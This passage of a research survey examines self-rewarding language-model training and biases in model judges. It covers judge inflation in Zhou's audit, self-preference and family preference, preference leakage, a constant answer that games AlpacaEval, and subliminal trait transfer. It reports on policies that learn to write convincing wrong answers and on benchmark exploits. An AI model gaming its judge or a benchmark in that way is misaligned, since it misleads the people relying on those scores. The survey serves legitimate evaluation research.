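Almost all of the gain came from the old rejected answers. Adding the future model raised the final raw score by 0.4 points, though it raised the length-controlled score more, from 25.73 to 27.94. T-SPIN uses the initial model's answers in a similar way.

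The repair raised the raw win rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 18.14 to 35.90 per cent, but raised that of Llama 3.1 70B by less than one percentage point. The gains outside conversation were small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the repaired method solved about four more problems than ordinary self-rewarding.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the policy's grades with those of AutoJ, a separate judging model. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ worked about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version worked clearly better under both methods. Self-judging therefore had no special advantage over a good outside judge.

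### What the proof of self-rewarding proves

A wider contrast between two answers helps only if the model ranks the better one higher. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but their definition of success doesn't involve correctness.

They replace the written grades with a simpler reward, the log-probability that the model itself gives an answer:

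$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

With this reward and the current policy as the reference, the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Each round raises the probabilities to a power greater than one and rescales them, so likely answers become likelier. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer half the time, the right answer 30 per cent of the time and another wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the first wrong answer's share rises to 66 per cent after one round, 87 after two and 98 after three.

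By the standard of the main theorem, this is a success. The theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;q^{\,T-1}\right], \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

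Here $n$ is the number of samples per round and $\gamma$ measures how far the top answer leads the runner-up. $\kappa_0$ is one divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, averaged over prompts. $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round.

Fu and colleagues emphasise that the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model. But $c$ covers the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the second term is never larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve this bound, and what remains still depends on how unsure the starting model was on its worst prompt.

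The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". In its account, the model first becomes consistent and then learns efficiently. But the reward is the same in both stages, so the second adds no information about the truth.

Sharpening can still improve a model. If the right answer is the most likely one on 70 per cent of problems but only half of the model's samples are correct overall, making the model always give its most likely answer raises accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent. It also makes the model consistently wrong on the other 30 per cent of problems. The proof doesn't cover a judge that reads an answer and assesses it, which is the feature that made self-rewarding attractive.

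### An audit with a hidden answer key

A model's judgments of its own samples are easiest to check on problems with known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about GSM8K problems and hid the answer key from both the policy and the judge.

Zhou ran two rounds of training. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the same model judged whether each final answer was correct. Zhou then used DPO to train the policy on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. Zhou turned off the policy's usual reasoning and asked only for a final answer and a trace of the working in a fixed format. This was meant to keep accuracy low, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to catch.

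The judge accepted 72 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to the 1,319 test questions before training and 94 per cent afterwards, averaged over three runs. True accuracy, however, went from 21 per cent to 20 per cent.

Measured against the answer key, the judge overestimated accuracy by 0.51 before training began, and training on its verdicts raised the overestimate to 0.74. In longer runs of five rounds, the judge's acceptance rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still barely changed.

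The policy and the judge were the same model, so training could have made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou gave the new answers to a frozen copy of the original judge. On a subset of 128 test questions, its rate of *false acceptances*, the share of wrong answers that it accepted, still rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model, which shows that the answers had changed. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the result. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

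A control run used the answer key as the reward and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The gap between the judge and the key moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. With the judge as the reward, the acceptance rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. But the model learned very little mathematics in two short rounds even from perfect verdicts, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about what it could learn from judging itself in a longer run.

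### Other judges and a panel of three

The new mistakes also fooled models that had played no part in the training. Zhou had several judges assess the 4B policy's answers from before and after training. *Discrimination* in the table is the share of right answers that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a judge that can't tell them apart scores zero.

| Judge | False acceptances before | After | Discrimination before | After |
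|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own model) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did, yet it accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Llama alone accepted 57 per cent, so adding the other two judges made almost no difference. These figures come from the run with the mildest result; the panel's average over three runs was 65 per cent.

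A panel works well only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90 per cent of the plausible ones and 10 per cent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer only 12.5 per cent of the time, but they do so 36.5 per cent of the time because they tend to accept the same ones. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 73 per cent. Zhou proves that no voting rule avoids this problem as long as every judge responds to the same signs of plausibility and an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

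Using the panel as the reward increased the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted, from 41 per cent to 73 per cent by the end of training. The share accepted by a Qwen3 14B judge that took no part in training rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

A single, stricter judge from another model family reduced the gap somewhat, though Zhou counts this among the failed defences. When the Qwen policy was trained on Llama's verdicts, the final gap was still large at 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same 128 questions.

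### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate is

$$p = a s + (1-a) f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-s) \le 1-a$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, because $f$ and $s$ are then both 1 and the gap is $1-a$. The gap can therefore be as large as 0.8 for a policy that is right 20 per cent of the time, but no more than 0.1 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

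This form of the bound can't be violated, because an acceptance rate never exceeds 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The version that uses accuracy measured before training could be violated if training made the policy much less accurate. The useful finding is how close the gap came to the limit.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False acceptances after training |
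|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

The dramatic result came from a model that was not allowed to reason. With reasoning, the gap was about 0.09, and on TruthfulQA the judge slightly underestimated the policy. The judge was still unreliable, accepting 54 per cent of the wrong answers. The gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers left.

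For the same reason, the problem could return on tasks that are hard for a model even when it reasons. Zhou tested a small Qwen3 model on recent programming problems with reasoning on and no further training. It solved 30 per cent, and its own verdicts overestimated this by 28 percentage points. In a related test, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem and Zhou kept one that the judge rated highly. Selecting from all 16 raised the overestimate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests hardly changed, from 27 to 29 per cent.

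Training on self-judgments doesn't always inflate them. Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. The acceptance rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three runs, with no real change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, probably because it was strict at the start, accepting only 13 per cent of its own wrong answers.

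### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the Qwen3 4B judge to solve each problem itself before scoring the answer and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. This fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison and a policy's answer passed only if it matched.

This works because the judge now accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptances therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen3 4B judge solved about 93 per cent of the problems, which puts the limit at about 0.07, and the actual rate was presumably lower because most of its errors wouldn't have matched the policy's. The earlier figure of 0.719 is about ten times this limit, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions, and the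 answer it was shown was influencing its verdict.

Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished gave the same result on the full test set. The false acceptance rate was 0.012 before training and 0.010 afterwards, and the judge accepted 97 per cent of right answers. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, and accuracy again stayed flat.

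The experiment made the task easier than usual. The judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, while the policy, the same model with its reasoning turned off, solved only 20 per cent. In normal use, the policy would reason too, and its remaining mistakes would more often be ones the judge also makes. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems first was a Qwen3 4B model with reasoning on and up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the ordinary judge had 256. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more thinking rather than from solving the problem before judging.

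The judge also has to be able to do the task. On the programming problems, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge. But it raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

Above all, the procedure needs questions with a definite answer. Correct solutions to a GSM8K problem end in the same number, so a program can compare them, but two good letters of condolence may have hardly a sentence in common. If the judge wrote its own letter first and accepted only a match, it would reject almost everything. If it accepted letters of similar quality, it would again be judging by impression. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests, but leaves this to future work.

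### Kimi K2's self-critic

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to use checkable tasks to make its model more reliable on open-ended ones. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on both kinds of task at once. For mathematics, logic and code, the reward comes from answer keys, unit tests and similar checks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own answers in pairs and ranks them.

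The critic first trains on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, then compares answers using three sets of criteria. A general set covers clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. A second set bans particular tricks, including compliments to the user at the start of an answer and any sentence explaining why the answer is good. Such self-praise also inflated scores in *Writing-Zero*. People write the third set for specific kinds of prompt.

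Throughout training, the developers also update the critic on the policy's latest answers to the checkable tasks, where the correct verdict is known, so the critic's errors continue to be corrected as the policy changes. They hope that practice at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics also improves the critic's judgment of essays.

That assumption is plausible but hard to test from the published results. Kimi K2 won 85 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on a later version of Arena-Hard, but that result reflects the whole training process, not the critic's contribution alone. Essays can also have kinds of faults that answers to arithmetic problems don't.

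The developers report that the critic may prefer confident answers even where the evidence is uncertain. This is a likely side effect of its criteria, which penalise disclaimers and hedging such as "I might be wrong", and favour a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Corrections from mathematics problems would do little to fix this, because those problems have definite answers and confidence is usually appropriate once the answer is right.

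### Filtering the tasks

A model can also write its own training questions, which adds another way for the loop to fail. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B-Base in *Survive or Collapse*. One prompt makes the model a *proposer*, which writes a short Python program and an input for it, and another makes it a *solver*, which predicts what the program will print. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails.

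The experiments varied the filter and the reward. The filter, or gate, admits a program to the training set only if it runs and produces the same output twice. A *grounded* solver receives a point for predicting the true output, while an *intrinsic* solver receives the share of its 16 attempts that give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. A grounded proposer measures the solver's failures against the true output, and an intrinsic proposer measures them against its own claimed output.

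They repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 in the artificial language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.63 |
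| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself (the intrinsic solver) did almost as well as one that learned from the true outputs (the grounded solver). Without the filter, performance fell to nearly zero in every Python run. The intrinsic solver learned to give the same answer for every program, which earned the maximum reward. The grounded solver's training set filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so even the "true" output was no longer useful for training.

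Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the reward, and that no reward they tested is enough without it. The second claim is true only of Python. In the artificial language, every program that runs has one definite output, so the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting level without the filter. Pu and colleagues argue that the language itself serves the filter's purpose here. The filter is also an outside check, because it runs the programs. The successful run with two intrinsic rewards therefore still relied on an anchor, but one that tests the questions rather than the answers.

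They also tested a leaky filter that admits a fixed share of the programs it should reject, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the test problems hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 at a leak rate of 20 per cent but fell to 0.004 at 40 per cent. Even then, an average that included other tasks remained slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

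Some of the more detailed results may not be reliable. When the filter began to leak 5 per cent after 150 clean steps, accuracy fell to 0.48, yet a run with the same leak from the start ended at 0.67. A later leak should do less harm, so individual runs probably vary a good deal. Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox", in which a proposer with access to the true outputs makes an intrinsic solver collapse faster. They suggest that the proposer's cleaner programs make it easier for the solver to agree with itself. In the artificial language, however, the same combination ended at 0.38, well above the 0.18 of the fully intrinsic run.

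The model eventually stopped improving, even with a perfect filter. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's programs entered the training set. The solver kept learning from stored problems for a while, then stopped. Loosening the filter didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside.

Well-posed questions are not enough when the reward comes from a judge that reads the answers. The problems in Zhou's audit were all clear and had a single correct answer, so a filter like this one would have admitted them. The judge's acceptance rate still rose far above the policy's accuracy. Pu and colleagues tested rewards based on agreement and on true outputs, but not a prompted judge. Accuracy did not collapse in either study with well-posed questions, but agreement among a solver's answers carried enough information to improve the policy, while the judge's verdicts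 in Zhou's experiment mostly trained the policy to write wrong answers that looked right.

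## Measurements of how judges favour their own and related models' text

When a language model acts as the judge in a training run, many factors affect the result, so it is hard to tell how much comes from the judge's preferences. Researchers can isolate those preferences by having the judge assess fixed answers from known sources, without training any model on its judgements.

### Self-preference and self-recognition

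*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above text that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested it with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each judge chose the better of two unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person. Swapping the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25 per cent of the time and Llama 2's 89 per cent of the time, so the researchers averaged each judge's confidence over both orders.

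If two models use the same standard to judge the same pairs of summaries, one by each model, the fractions of pairs in which they prefer their own summary should add up to one. The total was higher for every two models compared. That alone doesn't prove favouritism, because a model may write to the same standard it uses to judge.

The researchers then asked the models which summary was their own. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 per cent. The strength of a model's preference for its own text rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise that text. When the researchers labelled the summaries and swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as theirs on one of the two sets of articles.

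Panickssery and colleagues suspect that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, but say the correlation between recognition and preference doesn't prove this. Fine-tuning also made the judges more confident in general, which pushes both scores away from one half and could produce part of the correlation.

### Separating bias from quality

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent quality judgment from the score a model gives itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers and finds that much of stronger models' self-preference is justified. Harmful self-preference persists mainly on questions that the judge answered badly.

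But a judge that can't solve a problem is also likely to misjudge other models' answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by swapping the judge's losing answer for another model's losing answer to the same question. With $s(a,b)$ for the probability that the judge picks $a$ over $b$, self-preference is

$$\Delta = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

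where $o_J$ is the judge's own answer, $o_K$ the substitute and $o_R$ the better answer that both compete against. Four of their results show how much the control matters.

| Judge and task | Picks its own losing answer | Picks another model's losing answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, competition mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
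| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B judges these questions poorly but shows no particular bias towards its own mistakes. The two larger models do show this bias, although their figures come from only 58 and 20 questions.

On average across their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90 per cent of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. That average counts a reversed preference as a reduction of more than 100 per cent, so judges that favoured other models' errors partly offset judges with a clear bias towards their own. The reversal on summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues had used, also needs some caution because GPT-5, which belongs to the same family as the judges under test, was used to identify the worse summaries.

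Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores in at least 81 per cent of their ratings on each criterion. These changes reduced the difference to 0.003 points.

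Labels had a larger effect. The same selections averaged about 4.9 when the prompt labelled them as the judge's own and 4.5 when it attributed them to another language model, regardless of who had made them. A developer can avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote an answer. But removing the prose also removed any familiar phrasing, so the experiment can't rule out a preference for text that reads like the judge's own.

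### Preference for relatives

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found evidence that judges favour answers from other models in their own family. They had judges from four open model families compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge rated its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues took one family's answers at a time and compared how much support they received from different judges. Measuring how much more a judge supports its own family than the others would mix bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen's judge favoured its relatives by 16 points and Yi's by none, largely because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

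| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four judges favoured answers from related models, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not change the effect. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. Judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

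The true preference may be somewhat larger, because the researchers counted a comparison as a tie if the judge picked a different winner when the order changed, which happened in 55 per cent of comparisons.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour an unrelated model that has learned from the judge's text. Li and colleagues call this *preference leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. They used versions of the students without earlier instruction training, because that training might have included another model's text. The three teacher models then judged their students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

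For teachers A and B, let $W_{AB}$ be the win rate that judge B gives to A's student. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac12\left[\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A} + \frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right], \qquad \bar W_A = \frac{W_{AA}+W_{AB}}{2}$$

with $\bar W_B$ defined in the same way. Suppose judge A gives its own student 62 per cent of the wins and judge B gives that student only 38 per cent. The average is 50, each judge has raised its own student's win rate by 12 points, and the score is 12/50, or 24 per cent. The score is therefore a relative increase and about twice the number of win-rate points when the students are evenly matched.

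Li and colleagues varied the relationship between teacher and judge using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

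The often-quoted figure of about 24 per cent comes from one pair of teachers and one student model. Across all six combinations in the main experiment, the score ranged from −0.1 to 27.9 per cent and averaged about 15. It was close to zero whenever the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama. A low score means the two judges agreed, but they would also agree if both favoured the same student for a bad reason.

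The judges could not identify their own students' answers much better than chance, so a judge can favour those answers without the explicit recognition that Panickssery and colleagues studied. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, because a small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82 per cent of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

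Leakage can make training look more successful than it was. If a developer trains a model on GPT-4o's answers and then uses GPT-4o to compare it with an equally good model, the trained model might win 62 per cent of the time. Comparing the trained model with the same model before training has the same problem, because training has made its answers more like the judge's. This bias could have affected the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, which used GPT-4o as both teacher and final judge.

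Li and colleagues' score can't simply be subtracted from such results, because it depends on how the students were trained. It fell to 5.2 per cent when they learned through DPO, with GPT-4o and Gemini supplying only verdicts on pairs of answers. Students may pick up less of a teacher's style this way, because they learn only which answer it chose instead of imitating its whole text.

### A fixed answer that wins 86.5 per cent of comparisons

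More basically, a model can score highly on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark in many of these experiments, while ignoring what the user asked. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same crafted answer to every prompt. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent, more than twice the 38.77 per cent of the best SPPO model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of ten on MT-Bench. The researchers designed the answer without using the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented these scores.

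A high win rate therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers are good, even after a correction for length. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models get their scores this way, because people designed this answer to exploit the judge and any reader would notice. Subtler tricks are a greater concern in training, where thousands of updates reward whatever the judge scores highly. A developer can catch crude tricks by reading a sample of the winning answers, but can check for subtler ones only with human judges, an answer key or a model judge that makes different mistakes.

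### Whether outside judges make different mistakes

Judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of these cases, against 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

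Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often than models from different companies did. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Using one model's answers as the key for marking others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests nine judges on 39 models for a related bias, a preference for models that behave like the judge.

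Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

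Choosing judges from different families made their errors only slightly less correlated. The correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be differences of convention, because the models called sentence pairs contradictory more readily than people did and many items were ambiguous. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed correct choices. It chose correctly 92.7 per cent of the time there, compared with 95.5 per cent for its best member.

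The results in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) are hard to interpret for the same reason. Three language models judged 84 cases that another judging model, Decider, had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if the errors were independent. The judges may share a blind spot, or the written criteria may clearly support an answer that the human label contradicts.

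A judge from another model family is still often the better choice. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checks the first judge's verdict for biases such as deference to authority. When Qwen2.5 72B was the first judge, GPT-4o corrected more of its bias than a Qwen-family checker did on three of four bias types. An outside judge also lacks the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured. It offers much less protection against mistakes that most models make, which fits Zhou's finding that wrong answers optimised to satisfy one judge also fooled judges from other families.

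### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The biases described so far depend on features that someone could in principle find in the text, such as style or a plausible error. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, *subliminal learning*. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats, although the lists contain no mention of cats.

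In the main experiments, a student model was trained to imitate a teacher that shared its starting point. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The *LoRA Artifact* paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without LoRA, and between models with different starting points and architectures, though mostly in small models that had learned only to predict text.

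A judge has less room to pass on a trait in preference training, because it supplies only a choice or a score. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices alone can pass on a trait. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A copy of the same model then scored each list by how much more likely the list became when the copy's instructions said that it loved a certain animal. The list with the largest increase became the chosen answer for DPO, and the list with the smallest increase became the rejected answer.

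The table gives the difference in preference for the animal between a student trained on these pairs and one trained with the labels reversed.

| Animal | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| Lion | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The judge's choices alone did pass on the trait for cats and lions. The effect strengthened over repeated rounds only when the student imitated the chosen lists. It weakened under DPO, although Magistrali and colleagues say that repeated rounds strengthen it. The effect was also weak and inconsistent when the judge gave its verdict in words, as judges normally do. When the judge's love of cats came only from an instruction, the student trained on reversed labels ended up preferring cats more.

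Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar but smaller effect with GRPO. Small Llama and Qwen models, the students, wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge built on the same model scored each list by the likelihood it assigned to it. The students' preferences shifted towards the judge's favourite animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shift typically changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and the animals the students named often hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

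Using models from different families is not a complete safeguard when someone selects the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which one model picks 25,000 preference pairs from an existing 740,000. The selected pairs look unrelated to the intended trait, but DPO on them made student models more sycophantic. Such effects can carry over to different student models.

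### From a judge's bias to its effect on training

None of these measurements gives the size of the effect in a particular training run. When the policy writes both answers, a judge's bias toward that model family's style raises both scores, and most of the bias cancels because only the difference between the scores affects the update. If another model wrote one of the answers, the same bias can determine which answer wins.

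Repeated training makes the effect even harder to predict. In Chen and colleagues' theory, even a 51 per cent preference for longer answers, which a fixed test would barely detect, can grow into a strong tendency. But a much larger bias might have almost no effect if the run is short or includes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference.

To measure the effect directly, a developer would have to repeat the run with an unrelated judge of similar accuracy, then compare the two trained models using human ratings or an answer key. Li and colleagues' DPO experiment comes closest because it trained students on verdicts from two judges, but the same judges also scored the results.
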